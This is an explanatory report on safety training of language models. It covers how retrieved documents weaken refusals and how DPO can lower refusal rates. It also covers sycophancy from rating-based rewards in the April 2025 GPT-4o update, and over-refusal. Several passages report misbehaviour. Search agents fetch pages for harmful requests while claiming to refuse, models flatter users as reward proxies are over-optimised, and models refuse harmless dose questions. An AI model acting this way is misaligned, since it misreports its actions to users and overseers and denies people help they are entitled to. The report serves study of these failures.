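Yu and colleagues go further and conclude that the loss of safety is largely independent of what the system retrieves. In their experiments, the number of documents and the accuracy of the search made little difference. But they did not test deliberately irrelevant documents. Such documents did not weaken refusals in either the Ottawa study or that of Nawal and colleagues, so the topic does seem to matter.

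All of these results rely on automated judges, which sometimes disagree. In the Bloomberg study, Llama Guard 2 agreed with another safety classifier on 85% of answers. In the Ottawa study, agreement between pairs of classifiers ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One classifier flagged 0.2% of the responses about fraud, while the other two flagged about 15%. The main patterns were similar whichever classifier the researchers used, so the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the rates. What counts as harm also varies with the application. The Bloomberg categories include unlicensed legal and medical advice, but a pharmacy's assistant might properly answer some of those questions.

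### Models that search for themselves

A search agent can refuse a request before it reads anything. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with simpler systems. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B on 313 harmful requests.

| System | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| No search | 14% |
| One automatic search for every request | 51% |
| Agent that chooses when to search | 27% |
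| Agent trained only to answer questions correctly | 36% |
| The same trained agent, with unsafe documents filtered out | 35% |
| Agent trained for both correctness and safety | 0.2% |

Filtering the documents barely helped, which fits the Bloomberg arithmetic. Training the agent for safety while it searched worked far better. Zhan and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to ordinary questions, safe and helpful replies to harmful ones, and safe search queries. The agent's accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. These results suggest that a model can keep refusing harmful requests when it retrieves documents if its safety training includes retrieval. A smaller model with 3 billion weights improved less and still gave harmful answers to 49% of prompts written to get around its refusals.

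The timing of a search can matter as well. Nawal and colleagues' agents scored 2.66 when they fetched a page as part of a harmful request, and 2.44 when they fetched the same page on a neutral instruction before receiving the harmful request. The researchers suggest that a model is less likely to refuse once it has begun to act on a request.

Large commercial models have the same weakness, but to very different degrees. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, pages arguing against the harmful act raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.61. *SciHazard* (2026) tests scientific risks in newer systems that carry out long research tasks. It reports that OpenAI's o3 refused 82% of requests as an ordinary model but only 45% as o3 Deep Research. Google's Gemini Deep Research produced content that scored 29% higher for harm than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.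 These products may differ from the ordinary models in training and instructions as well as search access, so retrieval may not explain the whole gap. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, and the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

An agent may also say it refuses a request while acting on it. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open-weight models a tool for fetching web pages and sent them harmful requests that named a page. In 34% of the cases where a model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. Three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, fetched the page for 21% to 44% of the harmful requests. Fetching a page does little harm, but an agent that could place orders or send messages could do real damage while telling the customer it had refused.

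SFT on written refusals sometimes fixed this. After training on 80 harmful requests paired with refusals and 80 ordinary examples, three of the seven models fetched far fewer pages for harmful requests and still fetched nearly all the pages for harmless ones. Three others stopped using the tool properly, and the seventh fetched fewer pages for harmless requests. Each result comes from a single training run, so the results show only that training a model to refuse in writing can also lead it to refuse to act, and that an operator should not rely on this.

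These studies all used genuine documents, but another paper with the short title *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows that unreliable or planted pages can also mislead agents into giving unsafe answers.

### Testing with the documents in place

The pharmacy's leaflets are reliable, but they are also relevant to dangerous questions and often answer them. A patient leaflet usually gives the maximum dose and describes the effects of taking too much. A question about overdoses would therefore often retrieve a document that contains the answer, the condition in which all five Ottawa models did worst. In that condition, Ministral and Qwen also gave more harmful responses about suicide and self-harm. The chain can't simply remove the overdose section, because a customer who has taken too much by accident urgently needs it.

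It should test the whole assistant, with the real search, leaflets and system prompt, and put the same questions to the model alone to see whether the documents are weakening refusals. A list of known attacks on the bare model may also miss the requests that work against the finished system. An and colleagues found that prompts optimised to defeat Llama 3 8B's refusals without documents mostly failed once they added documents.

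A small test can easily miss unsafe answers. If an assistant answers 9.2% of harmful questions unsafely, as Llama 3 8B did, and each question is an independent trial, a 20-question test has a 15% chance of finding no unsafe answers. With 50 questions, the chance is below 1%. For a system with a 1% failure rate, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the test would need about 300 questions to bring that chance down to 5%. Pharmacists should read a good share of the answers, since the automated judges disagree so often, and record whether each refusal came from unwillingness or missing information. If the assistant can search or place orders, the chain should also check its action log.

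If the tests find unsafe answers, stricter instructions are the easiest thing to try. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, such instructions usually raised refusal rates, but often not to the level the models reached without retrieval. A filter on the finished answers can catch more. In Nawal and colleagues' study, a filter left about 5% of the agents' answers harmful, but it also wrongly flagged between 21% and 25% of acceptable answers. The pharmacy could send flagged answers to a pharmacist. The chain should also test ordinary questions about doses, to check that a parent asking how much medicine a child can take still gets an answer.

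## Demonstrations compared with preferences: from InstructGPT to reasoning models

If the pharmacy chain's assistant still approves extra tablets despite stricter instructions and a filter, the chain can train the model. Its pharmacists could either write good replies, called demonstrations, for the model to imitate through SFT, or mark the better of two replies for preference training. Since 2022, models trained only on demonstrations have mostly done worse in comparisons with preference-trained models. The usual explanations are only partly right, and recent experiments suggest that much of the gap depends on which demonstrations the developer uses.

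### InstructGPT

Most of the later work builds on InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI described in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 in three stages: SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning (RL). About 40 contractors wrote the example answers for SFT. They then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, most of them written by the SFT model. The researchers trained the reward model on every pair in each ranking, so a ranking of nine answers supplied 36 comparisons. The RL stage needed prompts but no human-written answers.

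The contractors preferred the final model's answers to those of an SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had produced none of the training data gave similar ratings, so the models had not merely learned the tastes of those who had.

This was a strong result for RLHF, but it doesn't isolate the effect of preferences. The RLHF model was also trained with SFT, and then on tens of thousands more prompts and rankings, so some of its lead may come from the additional data.

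The result is also mainly about helpfulness. When labelling training data, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even if a request was potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues say that the models usually follow instructions that could lead to harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. On one test of toxicity, the SFT model was the least toxic of all, but raters liked its answers least. The researchers suspect that many of these answers were very short or degenerate, which would make them harmless but not useful.

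### One question, three replies

To see what a comparison adds to a demonstration, suppose a customer asks about taking two extra tablets and the model has only three possible replies. Reply A (probability 0.2) is good because it declines and offers a pharmacist. Reply B (probability 0.5) is dangerous because it approves the tablets. Reply C (probability 0.3) is acceptable and tells the customer to follow the leaflet.

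The model gives each reply a score $s$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}}$$

An SFT step on reply A changes the scores in the direction that raises $\log p_A$ fastest. The slope for A's score is $1-p_A$, or +0.8. For each other reply, it is minus that reply's probability, which gives −0.5 for B and −0.3 for C. B's score falls more than C's only because B was more likely. If their probabilities were swapped, the same step would lower the score of the acceptable reply, C, more than that of the dangerous one, B.

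A DPO step that prefers A to B depends on $\log p_A - \log p_B$. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, leaving $s_A - s_B$. The step therefore changes the scores of A, B and any other response in proportion to +1, −1 and 0. Rafailov and colleagues note that DPO also takes a larger step when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. In their tests, a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

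Reinforcement learning can use the quality of all three replies. Say the rewards are 1 for A, −1 for B and 0.5 for C. The average reward, weighted by probability, is −0.15. Each reply's score changes in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and this average, so the acceptable reply's score goes up too.

| | A (good) | B (dangerous) | C (acceptable) |
|---|---|---|---|
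| Probability at the start | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| SFT on A: change in score | +0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| DPO, A preferred to B: change in score | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| RL with the rewards above: change in score | +0.23 | −0.43 | +0.20 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The directions of the steps matter, but their sizes aren't comparable because developers set them separately for each method. If SFT went on long enough with this one question, A would become nearly certain, and B and C would both disappear. But the demonstration doesn't indicate that B is worse than C, and that information would be useful for questions that aren't in the training file.

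### When DPO goes wrong

The example assumes that training can change each of the three scores separately. In a real network, all three come from the same weights, so DPO can lower the probability of the answer it is supposed to make more likely.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed this with single prompts and one-word answers. The researchers trained OLMo 1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". On average over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while other words, including "Yes", became more likely.

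The reason lies in how a network computes scores. Before each token it produces a list of numbers, and a token's score is the dot product of that list with the token's own vector, $W$. To a first approximation, a DPO step shifts the list towards the difference between the two answers' vectors, so the score of any token $t$ changes by an amount proportional to

$$W_t \cdot (W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}})$$

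"No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so most of what they share cancels. The remainder may have little to do with "No", and the words whose vectors happen to point in the same direction as the remainder will gain the most.

The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. The pharmacy should therefore be wary of pairs in which both replies decline and one is just more polite. Pairs that contain a refusal and an approval are much safer to train on.

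DPO can also have no effect. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training measurements were almost perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The paper attributes the failures to a small dataset and the model's strong existing tendency to comply. This is one model with a billion weights, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones. Still, operators should judge DPO by the trained model's replies, because the training loss can look excellent even when the model's behaviour has not improved.

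### Situations the examples leave out

The most common complaint about SFT is that it covers only the situations in its examples. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), for instance, describes the safety results of SFT as dependent on dataset coverage. Good demonstrations are expensive because an expert has to write each one. With a reward model, a developer can train on any prompt without supplying an ideal answer.

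That is an advantage, although it partly moves the problem to the reward model, which is less accurate on unfamiliar answers. DPO, which has no reward model, can use only the prompts in its pairs.

Preference-trained models also fail in new situations. In the retrieval experiments, refusals weakened in models trained with various combinations of SFT, DPO and RLHF. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, start from earlier evidence that safety training with DPO is brittle out of distribution. They changed the order of the preference pairs in training, and harmful responses to out-of-distribution prompts fell by an average of 13.6 percentage points across three model families. An improvement of that size from reordering suggests that ordinary DPO uses its training pairs rather poorly.

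So coverage is a problem for any training on a fixed set of examples. It counts against SFT mainly because demonstrations cost so much to write.

### Many rules fit the same examples

A model can also reproduce every example correctly and still have learned the wrong rule. If all the refusals in the pharmacy's file concern painkillers, the file is equally consistent with "refuse to advise exceeding a dose" and "refuse to advise exceeding a dose of painkillers".

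*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on this, which used two tasks. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards, and the prompt stated how to count the face cards. In training, the jack, queen and king always counted as 10, so a model could get everything right by either following the stated rule or ignoring it and using 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, the model had to find a route through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast", then had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

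The researchers first trained Llama 3.2 Vision, which has 11 billion weights, with some SFT. They then continued from there with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. The reward came from a program that checked the model's answers, not from human preferences. The table gives the success rate under the new rules, which for navigation is the share of individual steps that were correct.

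| Task | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as an image | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL improved performance on the card game only slightly. The damage from further SFT is more striking, especially in text navigation, where the model almost completely lost an ability it had started with.

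The ambiguity of the examples can't fully explain this, because the RL model trained under the same single rule and would have earned full reward by always counting a king as 10. More plausibly, the starting model could already follow stated rules to some extent, and RL disturbed this ability less.

RL's gains depended on letting the model revise its answer several times after feedback from the checking program. With ten rounds, RL training improved performance under the new rule by about 6 points, compared with 0.5 points with only one round. RL also depended on the initial SFT. Every attempt to start from the base model failed because its rambling output contained nothing the checker could reward. RL also could not fix a model that had already had too much SFT.

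Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that the demonstrations were at fault. When they varied the instructions in the training prompts, models could no longer succeed by ignoring them, and SFT models handled new versions of the rules well. Adding worked reasoning to the answers helped with harder problems, such as larger puzzles. With both changes, ordinary SFT matched or beat RL on their tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) likewise notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning, and that another influential comparison used rather short training.

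Preference data can be ambiguous in the same way. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that unstable or conflicting updates in DPO can make a model's safety behaviour depend on patterns specific to one dataset. If every preferred reply in the pharmacy's pairs is longer than the rejected one, the model may just learn to write longer replies.

### Learning from other people's text

During SFT, the model predicts each token of an answer from the expert's correct text up to that point. In use, it continues its own text, including its mistakes. An assistant that has wrongly written "Yes, that should be fine" may never have trained on an example of taking it back. Robotics has the same difficulty, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, observes that successful demonstrations alone do not necessarily teach a robot to recover from failure.

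Training is on-policy when it uses the current model's own output, and off-policy when it uses text from elsewhere. Ordinary SFT is off-policy, while RLHF is on-policy because the reward model scores answers generated by the model being trained.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how this affects a model's existing skills. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they ran SFT and RL dozens of times with different settings, then compared models that had learned the new task equally well. The RL reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The RL models performed nearly as well as before on unrelated tests of knowledge, instruction-following and coding, while the SFT models did considerably worse. The decline was largest after SFT on mathematics, where even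 small gains came with sharp losses on the unrelated tests.

To find the cause, the researchers trained a model on the science questions in four ways, so that they could separate the effect of the answers' source from the effect of using incorrect answers.

| | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | Old skills largely kept | Old skills largely kept (ordinary RL) |
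| Answers from elsewhere | More forgetting (ordinary SFT) | More forgetting (SimPO, a relative of DPO) |

Training on the model's own output protected the old skills. Whether training also used incorrect answers made little difference. The method in the top left cell amounts to SFT in which the model writes several answers and a program keeps only the correct ones.

The three replies show why this is gentler. Suppose that A and C both count as correct. Throwing out B and keeping the others in proportion gives probabilities of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for C. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of this result from the original model is

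$$0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.2} + 0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.3} = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other way of eliminating B has a smaller divergence. SFT on A alone trains the model towards a probability of 1 for A, which is a divergence of $\log 5$, or about 1.61. Imitating the expert's demonstration also eliminates C, an acceptable reply, so it changes the model more than necessary.

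Divergence from the original model on the new task also predicted forgetting well. In a small image-recognition network, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method the researchers used. In the language models, it accounted for 71%. (These figures use divergence measured in the opposite direction, from the old model to the new one, which fitted slightly better.) When the researchers used SFT to train the small network on the set of correct labels closest to what it already produced, it forgot even less than with RL.

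This is good evidence that SFT does not have to be destructive. But the language models were small, the tests of old skills did not include refusals, and the results concern forgetting, which is only one reason to worry about SFT. The finding that incorrect answers made little difference does not show that a model can learn to avoid dangerous replies without any in its training data.

The source of the pairs therefore matters in preference training. RLHF scores fresh answers from the model throughout training. DPO works from a fixed file, and if another model wrote the answers in it, DPO may have much the same side effects as SFT. An operator can reduce the mismatch by having its own model write both replies in each pair, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend. This does not guarantee success, since one of the three failed attempts in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* used pairs made this way.

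On-policy training does not even require preferences. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, first fine-tuned a model on demonstrations, then used the change that this had made as a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

An answer scores highly if SFT made it much more probable. The researchers then applied RL to the model's own answers, including answers to new prompts without demonstrations. Mistral 7B's average over four tests was 21.8 before training, 30.0 after SFT and 32.4 after the additional RL. Its scores improved in instruction following and chat but hardly changed in school mathematics. At least some of the improvement people attribute to preference labels may therefore come from training the model on its own answers.

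### Safety training for reasoning models

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) measured whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer, refuse harmful requests. None of the comparisons of SFT and RL above measured refusal. Reasoning models can be less safe than ordinary ones. On questions about deception, a 7-billion-weight model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.35 for safety, against 0.91 for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Qwen3 8B, which can answer with or without written reasoning, scored 0.71 with it and 0.90 without.

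The researchers fine-tuned the DeepSeek-derived model and Qwen3 on three public collections of safe reasoning: SafeChain, R2D-R1 and STAR-1. They also tried a preference method, contrastive pivot optimisation (CPO), on the R2D-R1 data. For reinforcement learning, they used only the prompts from STAR-1 and scored the answers with a reward model. AttaQ and AIR-Bench are safety tests with a best score of 1. The mathematics column gives accuracy on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school competition.

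| Training | DeepSeek-derived 7B: AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Mathematics | Qwen3 8B: AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.29 | 67.6% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 39.6% | 0.75 | 0.43 | 60.1% |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 41.7% | 0.79 | 0.55 | 68.3% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% |
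| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that SFT is insufficient for robust safety training and that RL is better. RL got the best safety scores on both models without harming their performance in mathematics. But the fair comparison is with SFT on STAR-1, which used the same prompts, and RL scored only 0.02 or 0.03 better on AttaQ and 0.07 better on AIR-Bench. The choice of SFT data made a far larger difference. On the DeepSeek-derived model, STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score by 0.39, while SafeChain did not raise it and made Qwen3 considerably less safe.

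The best data for one model may also do little for another. STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of Granite 4.0 Tiny, an IBM model with a different design, by only 0.02. Granite started from a higher score, which left less room for improvement, but the DeepSeek-derived model overtook it after training. The researchers suspect that STAR-1 suited the DeepSeek-derived model because DeepSeek-R1 had written the dataset's reasoning. When they measured how predictable the text was to each model, it was more predictable to the DeepSeek-derived one. This fits the results on forgetting, since familiar text requires a smaller change to the model.

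The small advantage of RL is itself uncertain. The AttaQ scores came from a different reward model than the one used in training, but the two may share biases. The tests did not include attempts to get around the refusals, and the models had at most 8 billion weights. A model could also score very well on both safety tests while refusing ordinary questions about medicines.

### Better examples or a better objective

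Several groups have since tried to close the gap by changing the SFT data. The most direct attempt is *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), which tests whether earlier comparisons gave SFT enough data. In RL, a model tries many solutions to each problem, whereas an SFT file may contain only one, so the researchers increased the number of problems and of correct solutions in the SFT data. With too few solution methods, SFT still did worse than RL on out-of-distribution problems, but it could catch up as the data covered more methods. Training on solutions from an RL-trained model also led to much better generalisation than training on solutions from Qwen3 14B. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) instead filters the SFT examples.

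Others have changed the SFT loss. In the usual loss, the improbable tokens in an example produce disproportionately large updates. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model already gives it. This takes one line of code, and the paper reports better results in mathematics and programming. *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) also reduces the influence of whole examples that fit the model badly, and has the model rewrite a few of the worst-fitting ones in its own words.

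These changes make SFT more like on-policy training, because the model learns mostly from text it might have written itself. However, they could be a poor choice for safety. If a model tends to approve the extra tablets, the words of a refusal are improbable, and a loss that gives improbable words less weight would teach the refusal more slowly. The evidence for these methods comes mainly from mathematics, code and visual reasoning, where the model can often already find a correct method.

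Most of this literature studies tasks whose answers a program can check. If the task is to write an arithmetic expression that equals 24, a developer can generate thousands of solutions and automatically discard the wrong ones. But no program can reliably check whether a reply to a worried customer is safe, so people have to judge it, either directly or through a reward model. Filtered SFT then relies on much the same human judgements as preference training. Those judgements can be wrong. Reward models sometimes score agreement with the user above accuracy, and OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

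### What developers combine

Developers rarely use only one method. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still describes SFT as a common first stage before RLHF, and *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) names RLHF as one of the main tools for safety.

SFT also prepares models for other kinds of reinforcement learning. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, calls this a "cold start", which gives the model enough basic skill to produce outputs that RL can reward. The examples often come from a stronger model or from the model's own earlier output. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the developer's report on a Korean reasoning model, describes such a pipeline. Another language model scored the general SFT examples for helpfulness and safety, and the developer removed those with low scores before training the model with SFT and then RL. Human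 or machine preferences therefore influenced the SFT stage too, through the choice of examples.

SFT is still important in safety training. Anthropic, for example, has considerably reduced misbehaviour by training models on answers that explain the reasons for good conduct.

The pharmacy chain could borrow from these pipelines on a small scale by having its own model write several replies to each of a few hundred realistic questions and asking pharmacists to mark them. The approved replies would serve as SFT examples that already suit the model, and a reply that clearly approves extra tablets and one that clearly refuses them would make a good pair for DPO. The model may never write a safe reply to some questions, however many times the chain asks, so a pharmacist will have to write those replies.

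## When the preference signal is wrong: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Pharmacists' time is expensive, so the chain might prefer to have customers rate replies with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI used a reward based on such ratings in an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days. The training had succeeded by one measure, since people who tried the new model before its release liked it. But the model had become sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users or praised them when it should have corrected them.

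### The update and its withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

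OpenAI says that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a Bloomberg test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it wrote them.

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In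 a later account, its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither account includes an experiment with the thumbs reward removed, so it is uncertain how much that reward contributed.

Before the launch, tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Measures in such trials include thumbs ratings, so OpenAI was partly checking the update with the same signal it had used to train it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had not asked them to look for. No test required for launch measured sycophancy either, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and launched the update despite the testers' unease, and later called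 this the wrong decision.

### How optimisation widens the gap

A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and optimising against it too much can make results worse, which is called over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect using a fixed reward model in place of human judgement. They trained a second reward model on labels from the first, then optimised against the second. Quality as scored by the first model rose initially and then fell.

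An invented example shows how this can happen. A customer wrongly believes that two extra tablets are safe, and the model can reply vaguely, correct the customer clearly or agree. The true values of these replies are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 2 and 3. It correctly ranks the correction above the vague reply but incorrectly ranks agreement highest. The table uses the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which makes each reply's probability proportional to its starting probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

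| Invented example | Vague | Correction | Agreement | Average reward score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69% | 30% | 1% | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 22% | 71% | 6% | 1.62 | 0.65 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 3% | 78% | 19% | 2.13 | 0.58 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | under 1% | 35% | 65% | 2.64 | −0.29 |

The reward score improves in every row, so a developer watching only that number would keep optimising. Mild optimisation helps because it mostly replaces vague replies with corrections. The harm begins once few vague replies are left to replace.

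Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. In the notation used here, the probability of agreeing with a false belief changes by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the probability of agreement before training, $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the agreeing replies, $m_0$ is the same average over the other replies, and $Z$ is the average over all of them. Agreement becomes more common whenever $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief has a $p$ near zero and usually changes little. But the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores, so under strong optimisation a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can outweigh a reward model that favours correction on average.

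Shapira and colleagues then checked real reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. They also had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward was higher for agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

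More preference data allows more optimisation, but not much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the model may drift from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further drift risks over-optimisation. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises $\log M$ from 9.2 to 11.5, which allows only about 12% more improvement. The result also assumes that the comparisons reflect true quality, apart from random noise. If users consistently reward agreement, a larger pile of their ratings will only teach the model that preference more precisely.

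### Whether people prefer agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human preferences. An automated grader scored how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claims. The researchers then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer scored higher and subtracted the share in which it scored lower.

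| Collection | Who chose the better answer | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is appropriate, since a good answer should agree with a user who is right. But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims is worrying, because those votes are the most similar of the three to thumbs ratings in a deployed product. The figure also fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, since that person may share the mistake.

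Most sycophancy may begin before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The datasets that most strongly activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy were all SFT datasets.

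This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy, so an operator can't avoid sycophancy by using demonstrations instead. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because the three model families learned from fixed preference pairs by DPO or a similar method, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward based partly on feedback from its own users. Shapira and colleagues found that a model trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model was more sycophantic than its SFT version.

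### Newer models

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. Other models are sycophantic too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite undeserved agreement, and the models agreed at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, they gave in to 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of messages from users who seemed open to it. An insistent pharmacy customer would belong to the first group.

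Putting a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. In its first account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI listed more personalisation among its responses. This result suggests that personalisation could make flattery worse, though it may also make users happier.

A study in *Science* by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and others looked at personal advice from language models. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, 11 models sided with the poster in 51% of cases where members of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single sycophantic conversation reduced participants' willingness to apologise or repair a relationship by up to 28%, and they preferred the sycophantic models.

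*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports more reassuring results. In its experiment, 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investing and sharing money. A chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet talking to it moved people away from that leaning on average, probably because it also gave them useful information. When the researchers made the chatbot more flattering, people found it less useful and enjoyed it less. Both studies can be right if people like some flattery but today's models already supply enough. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time.

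A drop in the average rate of sycophancy can hide a change in the kind of failure. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that sycophancy became less common across Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, but its correlation with loss of truthfulness rose from 0.30 to 0.50.

### The opposite failure: refusing harmless requests

A developer could stop a model from approving extra tablets by rewarding every refusal. The model would then also refuse to tell a parent the correct dose for a child. This is over-refusal, and a test of only harmful requests can't detect it.

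*Latent Personality Alignment* reports an extreme example from latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep refusing while software disturbs its internal activity. The training made Llama 2 almost immune to the attacks tested, but the model's score on harmless requests fell from 0.78 to 0.13. On a hard set of harmless questions written to look harmful, a Llama 3 model trained this way refused 99.6%. A model trained with the paper's own method, which uses statements about personality, refused 97.3%. The paper presents the lower rate as better calibration, but neither model would be much use to someone asking such questions.

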